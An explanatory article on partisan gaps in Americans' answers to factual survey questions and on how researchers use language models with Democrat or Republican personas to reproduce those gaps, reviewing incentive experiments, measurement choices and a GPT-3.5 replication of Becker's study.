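# Language models playing Democrats and Republicans: do they reproduce partisan gaps in factual beliefs, and do the gaps reach ordinary answers?

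## What are partisan gaps in factual beliefs, and do people mean what they say?

Democrats and Republicans in the United States often give different answers to survey questions that have a correct answer, such as how high unemployment is or whether the budget deficit has grown. A partisan gap in factual beliefs is the difference between the two groups' average answers to such a question. Political scientists have measured these gaps for decades and still disagree about how much of the difference reflects what people believe. The disagreement now also matters for research on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because researchers ask the models the same questions and instruct them to answer as a Democrat or a Republican.

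In December 2016, the last full month of Barack Obama's presidency, the US unemployment rate was a little under 5%. A survey respondent who had never seen that figure could still base a guess on their party or their view of Obama. When a Democrat is president, Democrats tend to describe conditions such as unemployment more favorably than Republicans do, and the reverse is true under a Republican president.

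*You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) recounts the best-known case, documented by the political scientist Larry Bartels. In 1988, at the end of Ronald Reagan's second term, the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, asked whether unemployment had got better or worse since 1980. It had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%, and more than 80% of strong Republicans said it had got better, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. By 1996 Bill Clinton was president and the budget deficit was shrinking fast, from $255 billion in fiscal year 1993 to $22 billion in fiscal year 1997. This time 39% of Democrats said the deficit had fallen, against 25% of Republicans. Most Democrats missed good news about their own president, so answers to the same question can show widespread ignorance as well as a partisan gap.

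### Facts, perceptions and preferences

Writers on this subject often conflate three kinds of survey question. Factual items have answers that can be checked, such as the unemployment rate, the change in average temperature over the past century, or the number of violent crimes police recorded last year. Perception items ask respondents to judge conditions, for example whether the economy is improving or whether crime is a serious problem nearby. Attitude items ask what respondents favour, such as a carbon tax or longer prison sentences. Party supporters differ on all three, but statistics can show that an answer is wrong only when the item is factual.

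The University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment measures perceptions of the economy, and it moves a great deal when the presidency changes hands. The regional news station KION reported that after Donald Trump won the 2024 election, the index for Republicans rose from 50 in September to nearly 82, while the index for Democrats fell from 91 in October to 71. Neither side may have made a factual mistake, because people who expect a new president's policies to help the economy and people who expect them to hurt it can agree on every published number and still answer differently.

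On climate and crime, a good deal depends on how the researcher asks. In a 2024 experiment, *Do you really believe that*, Republicans and Democrats first stated how far they agreed with certain claims and later gave numerical estimates, with money for accuracy. About 15% of Republicans vehemently rejected the claim that temperatures had risen over the past century. About 30% of Democrats strongly rejected any link between the racial make-up of an area and its crime rate. Those clusters of extreme answers were absent from the paid estimates. The most common answers of the two parties hardly differed on any of the measures, so what looked like a divide between parties was largely a minority at one end of each. (The experimenters call the agreement ratings "attitudes", although the claims themselves concern facts. Labels in this field need watching.)

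### Where a gap can come from

According to Prior and colleagues, four things shape a respondent's answer to a factual question: what they remember, how hard they search their memory, what they infer if they find nothing, and whether they report the result faithfully. Party loyalty can affect every step. People who follow one side's news may have learned one-sided or wrong information, and those who recall a fact that flatters their party may stop searching. Prior and colleagues also give the example of a Democrat who does not know the unemployment rate but infers that it must be high because Republicans control the White House.

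Other respondents know the correct answer is unwelcome to their party, so they give one that supports the party without believing it, either to show loyalty or to influence the poll's results. This is called expressive responding.

When people infer an answer they don't know, it is hard to say whether they believe it. *A Measurement Gap* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2025) distinguishes "partisan cheerleading", by people who know better, from "partisan guessing", by people who don't know and choose whatever answer suits their party. Guessers are not lying, but they did not have the answer in mind before the interview and may not keep it afterward. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a 2019 review article, points out that political scientists widely accept that respondents construct many answers on the spot, yet many of them have read partisan gaps as fairly direct evidence of different beliefs.

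The economists Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) turn these possibilities into predictions in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*. If people don't mean what they say, the gap should vanish when they are paid for accurate answers. If the gap comes from following different news, it should persist despite the payment, but both parties should give the same weight to new information that both see. If people reason toward the conclusions they want, the parties should weigh that shared information differently, even while trying to be right.

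### Paying for correct answers

To test whether people mean their partisan answers, researchers offered small bonuses for correct answers. A bonus changes only how hard respondents try and how much money they risk by favoring their party, not what they have read over the past year.

Prior and colleagues ran the test twice, on nationally representative samples of 618 people shortly before the 2004 election and 1,511 people in spring 2008. Each respondent answered five questions from a list that included the unemployment rate, the federal debt, the share of people without health insurance and the price of gas. Respondents could not answer "don't know", and a time limit of 45 to 60 seconds discouraged them from looking up answers. In 2004, a random group earned $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, one third of the sample earned $2 per correct answer, and another third got no money but read an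 appeal, partly in red type, to answer as accurately as they could.

Their measure of bias is the percentage of congenial errors minus the percentage of uncongenial ones. An error is congenial if it favors the respondent's party and uncongenial if it favors the other party. When George W. Bush was president, a Republican who underestimated unemployment made a congenial error, and so did a Democrat who overestimated it. People whose guesses favored neither party would score zero.

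| Both surveys together | No payment | Paid for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Congenial errors | 39.6% | 34.8% |
| Correct answers | 32.3% | 36.5% |
| Uncongenial errors | 28.1% | 28.7% |
| Bias (congenial minus uncongenial) | 11.5 points | 6.1 points |

Payment reduced bias by 5.4 points, or nearly half. This estimate is rough because its standard error is 2.6 points, so the true reduction could be anywhere from almost zero to about ten points. The appeal reduced bias about as much as payment did. In the 2008 survey, bias was 9.9 points in the control group, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with the red-type appeal. The incentives had about half as much effect when the question named President Bush, although that difference could be due to chance.

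Prior and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that many partisans can acknowledge inconvenient truths but don't bother to in an ordinary survey. They also cite the finding that, without incentives, respondents who knew more about politics gave more biased answers. With incentives that pattern disappeared, as one would expect if well-informed respondents had been withholding correct answers. This explanation fits less well with the effect of the appeal, which barely raised the share of correct answers (from 33.2% to 33.5%) and mostly moved people from errors that favoured their party to errors that hurt it. If these respondents had been hiding the truth, they would have become more accurate, so they look more like guessers who stopped guessing in their party's favour.

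Bullock and colleagues published a similar test in the same year and reached a conclusion closer to the guessing account. They too paid respondents for correct answers, which cut the gap by more than half. When they also paid respondents for admitting that they did not know, the gap fell by about 80%. Apparently, many of the partisan answers that looked confident came from people who did not know the answer.

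Shen and colleagues reached the same view without paying respondents for correct answers. In 2017 they asked 1,253 people online nine questions on topics such as Obama's birthplace, the causes of global warming and the budget deficit, and varied how strongly the format invited guessing. With the features common in commercial polls, respondents were 35 percentage points more likely to pick the correct answer when it suited their party. With a "don't know" option and a preamble saying that it was fine not to know, the gap was 21 points. It halved when the researchers counted only correct answers that respondents felt confident about. Gaurav Sood coauthored both this paper and the 2015 one, and he and his colleagues write in the later paper that their data contradict the earlier one's emphasis on cheerleading.

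Paying for correct answers has narrowed the partisan gap less on other topics. Peterson and Iyengar (2021) paid for correct answers on climate change, firearm sales, voter fraud and several other subjects, and the gap shrank by about a third, according to Rholes and Wabitsch. Their respondents could also consult news articles before answering. Those offered money were just as likely as the rest to pick a partisan source, the psychology news site PsyPost reported. In *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, Graham and Yair studied expressive responding in a different task, telling facts from opinions. They note that several studies of politically sensitive questions have found no expressive responding.

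The political scientist Matthew Graham has since reanalysed 44 studies with 242 survey questions. Treatments meant to curb expressive responding shrink partisan bias by about 25% on average, according to PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*, which is well below the figures from 2015. Graham also found no sign that the effect grows with education or strength of party identity, which fits poorly with the idea that knowledgeable, loyal partisans hide what they know.

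### Betting on the future

All of these quizzes cover numbers that already exist, so a paid respondent can look up the answer or try harder to remember it. To prevent both, Graham ran an experiment described in Dolan (2025), *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*. In April and May 2025, more than 2,800 US adults predicted GDP growth, the unemployment rate and the inflation rate before the government released the figures. Graham offered a random group $2 for a correct prediction.

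Without the bonus, Republicans' predictions were 0.44 standard deviations more optimistic than Democrats'. With it, the gap was 0.38, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Graham also scored the predictions simply as better, unchanged or worse than current conditions, and on that measure the bonus made no difference to the gap. The bonus did lead respondents to take longer and made them more likely to leave the survey window to look things up. Graham had also asked people to write down their thoughts before answering, and the paid group's reasoning was no more even-handed than that of the rest.

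This is compatible with the quiz results. People can answer a question about last month's unemployment rate from a remembered figure or from a general feeling about how things are going, and a bonus can push them to use the figure. For a statistic that does not exist yet, they have only the feeling. A forecast is factual in form, because it will turn out to be right or wrong, but people answer it by drawing on much the same material as they do for a perception item. If Democrats in the spring of 2025 sincerely thought the economy was getting worse, two dollars gave them no reason to predict otherwise. Partisans can shade their answers about known statistics and still mean what they say about the direction of the country.

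Rholes and Wabitsch also paid for forecasts but found a large effect, which complicates that account. They surveyed about 1,000 people in September 2024 and about 1,000 in March 2025, half of whom had taken the first survey, and asked them to forecast inflation over the coming year. Some participants got a flat fee, while others could earn up to $10 a year later, depending on how accurate their forecasts were. By a measure that compares the whole spread of answers in each party, paying for accuracy shrank the partisan gap by 75% before the election and 66% after it. The paper is a preliminary draft, but the effect is too large to ignore.

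The averages suggest how the two studies might fit together. In March 2025, unpaid Democrats predicted inflation of 14.9% on average, while unpaid Republicans predicted that prices would fall by 1.6%. Paid Democrats predicted inflation of 6.3%, and paid Republicans predicted a fall of 0.6%. The medians moved much less with payment, from 5% to 4% for Democrats and from 1.8% to 2% for Republicans. Much of the change in the averages therefore came from fewer extreme answers, the sort people give to make a point about the president. The median paid Democrat still expected about twice as much inflation as the median paid Republican. Graham's coding by direction would not detect the loss of extreme answers, and a gap measured in standard deviations may not detect it well either. This explanation is a guess, and a study that paid for both kinds of question on the same sample would provide a better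 one.

### When co-partisans compare answers

If a partisan gap is partly guesswork, it should shift when people see other people's guesses. The worry has been that the gap would widen if Democrats heard only from Democrats and Republicans only from Republicans. Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) tested this in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, using two web experiments with 1,120 participants each (2,240 in all, as Inverse reported). Participants estimated the answer to a factual question with political overtones, saw the average estimate of others from their own party, and could then revise their answer.

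Error fell and the gap between the parties narrowed, even though people in these groups had heard only from their own side. If everyone had moved the same fraction of the way toward their group's average, that average would not have changed. Each party's average moved toward the truth, so the people furthest from the truth apparently moved more than those close to it. The beliefs behind the gap were flexible enough for the least accurate people to shift somewhat toward others in their own party.

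In George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*, Becker cautions that the participants were motivated to be accurate, and that a group out to stir up controversy might behave differently. The incentive experiments suggest the same caution, since an ordinary survey gives people little reason to care whether they are right.

### From survey respondents to language models

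A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. The text it first learned from includes official unemployment figures and a great deal of what Democrats and Republicans have written about unemployment, much of it by people with no financial incentive to be accurate.

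A persona prompt tells a language model to answer as a described person or group, such as "You are a 52-year-old Republican from Ohio. What was the US unemployment rate in December 2016?" A simulated partisan is a model answering a persona prompt that includes a party or an ideology.

Silicon sampling means using a language model in place of human survey respondents. The researcher writes a persona prompt from the age, sex, state and party of each person in a real survey, collects the model's answers and compares them with what the real people said. The method is fast and cheap, and it allows experiments that would be slow to run on people; researchers have already repeated Becker's with models.

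Such simulations are usually judged against ordinary surveys, which don't pay respondents for accuracy. Suppose a model had to reproduce Democrats' inflation forecasts from March 2025. An answer of 14.9% would match the unpaid average, while 6.3% would look like a failure, though it would be closer to what Democrats said when they were paid for accuracy. A model that matches survey answers may therefore be matching what partisans say rather than what they believe, and the difference between the two depends on the question. Based on the human experiments, perhaps half of a simulated gap on a quiz about published statistics would not reflect anyone's settled belief, while nearly all of a gap on the direction of the economy might be sincere.

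## How is a model made to answer as a partisan, and how is the gap measured?

Silicon sampling dates from 2023, when Argyle and colleagues tried it on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so the researchers wrote first-person backstories for real respondents to the American National Election Study, giving details such as race, age, party, ideology and churchgoing. To simulate the 2016 election, they ended each backstory with "In 2016, I voted for" and recorded how likely the model was to continue with Trump or with Clinton. The average probability of a Trump vote was 43.2%, while 47.7% of the real voters had chosen him.

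Argyle and colleagues coined the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model's output mirror those in real groups. They proposed four criteria but set no threshold for meeting them. Readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones, and should be able to infer the respondent's background from the model's answers. The answers should follow naturally from the backstory, and the links between attitudes, background and behavior should match those in human data. To test the last criterion, they gave GPT-3 eleven of a person's survey answers and had it predict the twelfth.

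Their questions covered votes, political interest, churchgoing, feelings about the flag and the words people use to describe each party. None of these questions has the same correct answer for everyone. A model could meet all four criteria on them and still fail to reproduce the mistakes Democrats and Republicans make about the unemployment rate.

The results also depend on the set-up. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, reran the eleven-answers test in 66 ways, varying the model, the prompt format, the amount of background and the randomness of the output. Across the 53 set-ups that produced enough usable answers, the correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58, compared with 0.72 for the original GPT-3 data. A researcher who tried only one reasonable set-up could have reported either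 a success or a failure, depending on which one they chose.

### One simulation from start to finish

*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) simulates responses to three real surveys, including one in which 486 Americans rated false health claims in 2023. Its prompt opens with the country and month of the survey. The date matters because a model's training text spans many years.

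Next, the prompt tells the model to suppose that it is the person in the attached profile, which describes one real respondent's social contacts, demographics, attitudes and habits. The prompt then gives an item, such as the claim that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. The model has to rate it from 1 (inaccurate) to 7 (accurate), the same scale that the human respondents used, and return only a number.

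Researchers collect many answers to each question because a language model usually picks each word partly at random from a set of likely candidates, so its answers can vary. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones. Chuang, Suresh and colleagues (2023) reran Becker's experiment with language models in a paper also titled *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*. They had 35 simulated Democrats and 35 simulated Republicans answer eight numerical questions, and repeated the procedure twelve times.

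The temperature setting can determine the result. In another of Cummins's tests, two psychological scales had a correlation of 0.26 among real people and 0.24 in the best simulation. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5, with everything else the same, changed the simulated correlation to −0.18, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 changed it to zero.

The researchers then average the answers by party and must decide how to handle absurd ones. Chuang and colleagues dropped unemployment estimates of about ten times the true rate or more from both the human and simulated data. Such rules can change the averages a great deal, since a few extreme answers pulled unpaid Democrats' average inflation forecast in 2025 far above their median.

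Simulating more people helps only up to a point. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, tested eleven models on four tasks and found that group results stabilized at around 50 to 100 simulated people. Larger samples did not reduce systematic error, so if a model's typical Republican is wrong, simulating a thousand of them will not correct the result.

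The last step is to compare the model's answers with people's. Choi and colleagues could do this person by person because each simulated respondent had a human counterpart. Other studies compare only group averages or distributions. Wang and colleagues found that a model's predictions of individuals can improve while its match with the whole group gets worse, so good individual predictions do not guarantee a realistic partisan gap.

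Two samples of real people also differ from each other. When Cummins repeatedly split 85 respondents into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The simulated correlations typically differed from the human ones by 0.26. A fair test of a simulated gap is therefore whether it comes as close to the human gap as a second human sample would.

Researchers can also skip the role-play and ask a model to estimate how a group would answer. Meister and colleagues found that models describe a group's answers better than they simulate them, according to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026).

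### From a party label to a life story

The least detailed persona is just a party label. One version used by Chuang and colleagues reads, in full, "A typical Democrat in the USA." Simulated Democrats with this persona differ only through randomness in the model's output.

A demographic profile adds facts such as age, sex, education, income and religion. Chuang and colleagues went further and had GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, write short biographies. One describes Isabella Johnson, a 67-year-old retired teacher from Portland and strong Democrat who is passionate about social justice and enjoys birdwatching. She is not based on a real person, so her biography reflects what GPT-4 associates with Democrats. Biographies like this can bring stereotypes into a simulation before the first question. Several of the Republican ones mention limited government.

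*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave the model each person's full survey record, which contained their answers to more than 500 other questions in about 128,000 characters of text. Each simulated answer was scored by how close it came to the person's real one, relative to the length of the answer scale, with higher scores meaning closer answers. The model scored 0.748 with the full record, 0.746 with a profile of 14 demographic facts and 0.734 with no persona. Random answers scored 0.629, so a score that looks high can reflect very little knowledge of the individual.

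The most detailed personas are life stories. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The transcripts predicted people's survey answers considerably better than demographics did. The researchers withheld the answers they wanted to predict and removed questions that overlapped with others in the input. Otherwise, a model could copy the answer from the persona.

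Other researchers have language models generate the life stories. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) used such backstories to simulate what Democrats and Republicans think of each other. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) points out that a backstory may fit a range of people unless it states details such as age and sex.

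A longer description of a person is not always more informative. In Wang and colleagues' survey data, the most useful fifth of the attributes carried about half of the predictive information. Party is likely to be one of the most useful attributes for a question on which the parties disagree.

The model fills in whatever a persona leaves out. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Illusion of Intervention* that changing one part of a simulated experiment can also change traits of the simulated person that should have stayed fixed. In the same way, replacing "Democrat" with "Republican" in a persona with few other details may also change the age, religion or region that the model assumes. Real Democrats and Republicans differ in those respects too, so the resulting gap may be realistic, but it is not the effect of party alone.

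### The gap in numbers

The questions in these studies have different units, such as dollars, deaths and percentages. To put them on one scale, Chuang and colleagues express each group's average error as a percentage of the true value:

normalized group mean = 100 × (group mean − true value) / true value

A score of 0 means that the group's average is exactly right, and a score of 50 means that it is too high by half the true value. The partisan gap is the difference between the two parties' scores:

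partisan gap = (Republican score − Democratic score) × human direction

The human direction is +1 if real Republicans usually score higher on that question and −1 if real Democrats do. The gap is therefore positive when the simulated parties differ in the same direction as the real ones, and negative when they differ in the opposite direction. Becker's human data gave no reason to expect a difference on three of the eight questions. Those questions count as zero, which pulls the overall average toward zero.

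When the true value is negative, dividing by it reverses the order of the two parties' scores. One question asks by what percentage the unemployment rate changed under Obama, and the answer is −46. If Republicans guess −10 on average and Democrats −30, the Republicans' guess is higher, but their normalized score is lower, at −78 compared with −35. The difference is about −43, and multiplying it by the human direction for this question, −1, gives a gap of +43. When the true value is close to zero, even a small disagreement produces a very large score.

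The following example uses invented averages for a question whose true answer is 4.9%, the unemployment rate in December 2016.

| Invented example | Democrats' mean | Republicans' mean | Normalized scores | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 6.0% | 8.0% | 22 and 63 | about 41 points |
| Simulated partisans | 5.0% | 5.3% | 2 and 8 | about 6 points |

The simulation gets the direction right but reproduces only about 15% of the human gap.

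Chuang and colleagues average answers over three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, the simulated partisans saw what others in their party had said, so only the first round is comparable to an ordinary survey, in which people answer alone.

### Accuracy and fidelity

In the invented example, the simulated partisans' answers about the unemployment rate are much closer to the truth than the real partisans' answers. This makes the simulation more accurate but lowers its fidelity, which is how closely it matches the human group, errors included. An assistant should be accurate when a user wants the facts, but a simulated respondent should be wrong as often as the real one, and in the same direction.

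In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) had models repeat four classic experiments, and recent models reproduced the human findings in three. The fourth depends on people's errors in estimating quantities, and some models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, were too accurate to reproduce them. They called this a "hyper-accuracy distortion". *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) describes it as an especially vivid failure of algorithmic fidelity.

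Later models still have this problem. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites new reports of simulated pupils and search engine users who know too much. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), a test of role-playing models, found that how well a model stays in character is largely unrelated to its general competence. In one of its examples, a simulated elementary school student spontaneously solves a problem with formal algebra.

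Making a model less accurate is not enough to make it err as real people do. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) tested two ways of matching real students' average score: telling a model to answer only about two thirds of reading questions correctly, and turning correct answers into errors at random. Both fell short because real students' errors cluster on the harder questions. Simulated partisans' errors must also lean in the same direction as those of real Democrats and Republicans.

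The gap alone cannot measure fidelity either. If the simulated averages in the example had been 3.0% and 5.0%, the gap would have exactly matched the human figure of 41 points, even though both averages would have been three percentage points too low. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) recommends checking the two group averages as well as the gap, and the same advice applies to parties.

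### Measuring leakage

Leakage is a partisan difference in the facts that an assistant gives when nobody has asked it to play anyone. A user might mention being a Republican and then ask for the unemployment rate. The following measure is original here and does not come from the literature. It uses the same units as the partisan gap:

leakage = size of the gap between answers to users labeled Democrat and Republican − typical size of the gap between two batches of answers to unlabeled users

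The subtraction is necessary because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. Lin and colleagues note that sampling noise alone keeps their measure of the difference between two conditions above zero. The unlabeled batches should be as large as the labeled ones because small batches vary more.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the true rate is 4.9% and an assistant's answers average 4.9% for Democrats and 5.0% for Republicans, a gap of about 2 points on the normalized scale. If two batches of unlabeled answers typically differ by 0.05 percentage points, or about 1 point on that scale, that leaves about 1 point of leakage. The formula uses only the size of each gap, so the direction has to be reported separately.

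The formula leaves out the average of the answers given without a party label, which may not be neutral. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), when ChatGPT had no information about the user, its answers most resembled those it gave to left-leaning users.

*Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the similar term "knowledge leakage" for a different problem, in which a model's own knowledge affects the answers of a persona who should not have it. This makes the role-play less faithful, whereas leakage in the sense above makes ordinary answers less accurate.

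### What can fake a gap

A researcher can create a partisan gap by putting partisan opinions in the prompt. On the unemployment questions, Chuang and colleagues told simulated Republicans that they believed Obama had done "a poor job" of reducing unemployment, and told simulated Democrats the opposite. They added similar sentences to the five questions on which Becker had found a gap between human Democrats and Republicans. A model that then gives a higher number for Republicans may be following the added sentence rather than drawing on what it has learned about the party. Running the same prompts without the added opinions would separate these two explanations. For the question on unauthorized immigrants, the published list gives Republicans an opinion about military spending, which looks like a copying error.

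Using the wrong survey date can reverse a gap, because Democrats and Republicans swap views of the economy when the presidency switches parties. A model that answers a question about 2016 as if Trump were already president could wrongly show Republicans as more optimistic than Democrats. Stating the date may not be enough. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compared simulated answers with surveys from different years and found that matching the year more closely reduced the error on a fast-changing question about new technology but did not make the simulation valid overall. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) offers a more direct check, which is to simulate an annual survey and see whether the model's answers change when the human answers do.

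Shen and colleagues' experiment showed that forcing people to choose an answer inflates partisan gaps. Chuang's and Choi's prompts both forbid the model to decline to answer. If the human survey allowed "don't know", part of any difference between the model and people could come from the question format.

The effect of a restricted answer format on models is less clear. *GYROval* (2026) reviews studies that disagree about whether it strengthens or weakens the differences researchers are looking for. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), switching between closed, scaled and open questions often reversed the ranking of three small models. It is safest to use the human survey's format and then repeat the test with a different one.

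Finally, the model's training data may include the published results. Becker's study appeared in 2019, and the training data of GPT-3.5, the model behind Chuang and colleagues' ChatGPT simulations, run to 2021. A model that had memorized the published gap could reproduce it and still be useless on a new question. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested for memorization by asking models to recite the wording of survey items, but a model can memorize a survey's findings without memorizing its exact questions. Peng and colleagues avoided much of the problem by running new studies on people whose earlier answers they already had. For partisan gaps, the equivalent would be a survey conducted after the model's training cutoff.

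## Do simulated Democrats and Republicans give different numbers for the same fact?

Simulated Democrats and Republicans did give different numbers in 2023, but the gap in the best simulation was only about a sixth as large as the human gap, and nearly all of it came from one question. In the most direct test so far, Chuang and colleagues reran Becker's experiment with GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-33B, a freely downloadable model with 33 billion parameters. Both models are now several generations out of date, and the experiment has flaws that limit what we can conclude from its main figures.

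### Eight questions, three rounds

One of the 35 Republican biographies from GPT-4 describes Alice Thompson, a 29-year-old epidemiologist from small-town Ohio who believes in data-driven policies. The first prompt in the published template contains an instruction to role-play the person described and an added opinion, here that Barack Obama did a poor job of reducing unemployment. It then describes a three-round game in which a more accurate final answer earns more money, and includes a question about the unemployment rate at the end of Obama's presidency.

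In the second round, the model is told that the other players are all Republicans and is given the average answer of four of them. It answers again, is given a new average and answers a third time. Each simulated partisan does this for all eight questions. Each version of the experiment has 70 simulated partisans and is run twelve times, to match the twelve groups in Becker's data, for a total of 20,160 answers.

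Each model went through four versions. Two used the biographies, and two used only the label "typical Democrat" or "typical Republican", with names such as d_1 and r_1 in place of Alice Thompson. In one version of each pair, the model had to write out its reasoning before its final answer (a chain of thought). In the other, it had to give only a number.

The table shows the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to each question, both for people and for GPT-3.5 with biographies and no chain of thought, the version that Chuang and colleagues rated most human-like. Gaps are percentages of the true value and are positive when they run in the same direction as the gap among people.

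| Question | True value | Gap, people | Gap, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations to John Kerry's 2004 campaign | $224.6 million | – | – |
| Minority share of California's population, 2010 | 60.2% | – | – |
| Unemployment rate at the end of Obama's presidency | 4.9% | 23.4 | 3.9 |
| Tax revenue as a share of the economy, 2010 | 14.6% | 12.0 | −7.1 |
| Defense Department's share of federal spending, 2016 | about 15% | 37.7 | 25.8 |
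| Change in unauthorized Mexican immigrants, 2007–2016 | about −20% | 79.8 | 3.2 |
| Change in the unemployment rate under Obama | −46% | 13.9 | 0.2 |
| US soldiers killed in Iraq, 2003–2011 | about 4,500 | – | – |

A dash marks questions where Becker's data gave no reason to expect a gap. True values marked "about" are round figures from public statistics. Chuang and colleagues calculated the human gaps from Becker's data. For the first four questions, Becker had used logarithms, which reduce the weight of very high guesses, but Chuang and colleagues could not because the models sometimes gave negative numbers.

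### One question makes the gap

The average gap was 33.35 for people and 5.23 for the simulated partisans. (These averages match the figures for single questions only if one leaves out the three questions with no expected gap, rather than counting them as zero.)

Nearly all of the 5.23 comes from military spending. On the other four questions, the simulated gaps average 0.05, compared with about 32 for real people. In ordinary units, real Republicans put the unemployment rate about 1.1 percentage points higher than real Democrats, while simulated Republicans put it about 0.2 points higher than simulated Democrats. On taxes, the simulated parties differed in the wrong direction, with Democrats giving the higher figure.

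Chuang and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 4.66 to 5.81 for the average gap. All twelve runs used the same questions and the same 35 biographies per party, so the interval reflects chance variation in the answers. It doesn't measure how much the gap would change with other questions, and that uncertainty is much larger, since removing a single question takes the gap to zero.

### Biographies, party labels and chain of thought

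When GPT-3.5 had only a party label to go on, its simulated parties differed a good deal, but in the wrong direction.

| Average gap | With chain of thought | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, biographies | 3.37 | 5.23 | −1.86 |
| GPT-3.5, party label | −22.20 | −24.91 | 2.71 |
| Vicuna-33B, biographies | 5.68 | 4.36 | 1.32 |
| Vicuna-33B, party label | 3.94 | −0.14 | 4.08 |

Chuang and colleagues report that biographies raised the gap by 15.48 points on average. The increase was about 28 points for GPT-3.5 and about 3 for Vicuna, so the evidence that simulated partisans need biographies comes mostly from one model.

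The −24.91 isn't broken down by question, but a related result suggests where it came from. In a baseline test for the training experiment described below, GPT-3.5 had no biographies, and its gap was −78 on military spending and no larger than about 12 in either direction on any other question. Real Democrats give higher figures for the military's share of the budget than real Republicans do, presumably because people who think the country spends too much on something tend to think it spends a lot. A model that associates Republicans with wanting a bigger military budget might give them a higher figure instead. This is a guess, which a breakdown by question would test.

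The reported effect of chain of thought is harder to accept. According to Chuang and colleagues, it raised the gap by 13.64 points, with a confidence interval of 12.48 to 14.78. But the four differences in the table average only 1.56, and the largest is 4.08, so no weighted average of them could be 13.64. A simple average does reproduce the 15.48 for biographies, so the 13.64 appears to be an error, which the 2024 conference version repeats.

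The table gives little support to Chuang and colleagues' conclusion that a simulated partisan's written reasoning follows the persona more than the facts. For GPT-3.5 with biographies, the most human-like version, chain of thought made the gap smaller.

### Learning from their own side

Chuang calculates that the error of Becker's human groups fell by an average of 33.16% of the true value across all eight questions after participants saw their own party's average answers. The error of GPT-3.5's simulated partisans fell by 7.59% with biographies and no chain of thought, and by 1.08% when they reasoned before answering. The change in Vicuna's error ranged from a fall of 0.68% to a rise of 2.87%.

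Here too the result depends on one question, the number of US soldiers killed in Iraq, on which the simulated groups' error fell by 71.2% of the true value. Their error also fell on the campaign donations and the unemployment rate, by 7.7% and 2.3%, but it rose on the other five questions. Without the soldiers question, their error rises by an average of 1.5%. People also improved most on that question, by 183.2%, but they improved on six of the other seven, and their average error still falls by 11.7% without it.

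The soldiers question has so much influence because its answers have no natural upper limit. A guess of 45,000 deaths is wrong by 900% of the true value, and no sensible answer about California's population could be that far off.

The simulated partisans also had less to correct, because their average error stayed between 50% and 70% of the true value, compared with 80% to 120% for the human groups. The researchers discarded about one in twelve human answers as too extreme, but GPT-3.5 gave no such answers in any of its four versions. Its simulated partisans were better informed than real ones, which is the hyper-accuracy that Aher and colleagues had described.

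Chuang and colleagues also checked whether the averages moved for the same reason as in human groups, where the people furthest from the truth revise their answers most. They measured the correlation between the size of the first error and the size of the revision, adjusting for how far the first answer was from the average shown. The simulated groups improved only on questions where this correlation was clearly positive. On military spending it was 0.04, and their error rose by 11.5%.

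This suggests that feedback, when it works, affects models much as it does people. But the improvement may not depend on playing a partisan. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), models with no assigned party estimated the number of plastic disks in a glass jar in each of 14 photographs (the true numbers ranged from 38 to 589). Their estimates became somewhat more accurate after they saw other models' estimates, and discussion with other models helped more. If models without a persona improve this way, a fall in error among simulated Republicans is weak evidence that they resemble real Republicans.

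### Training on human answers

If prompts produce too small a gap, a researcher can try to train a larger one into the model. Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which means they trained it further on example answers. They trained one model on answers from the Democrats in Becker's study and another on answers from the Republicans, and gave neither a persona. The 2,747 training examples covered military spending, immigration, the change in unemployment and soldiers' deaths. They held back the other four questions to test the models.

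| | Before training | After training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap, trained questions | −26.68 | 28.53 | 43.80 |
| Average gap, held-out questions | 2.20 | 17.87 | 17.67 |
| Unrealistic answers, trained questions | 0% | 0.09% | 8.11% |
| Unrealistic answers, held-out questions | 0% | 29.94% | 8.64% |

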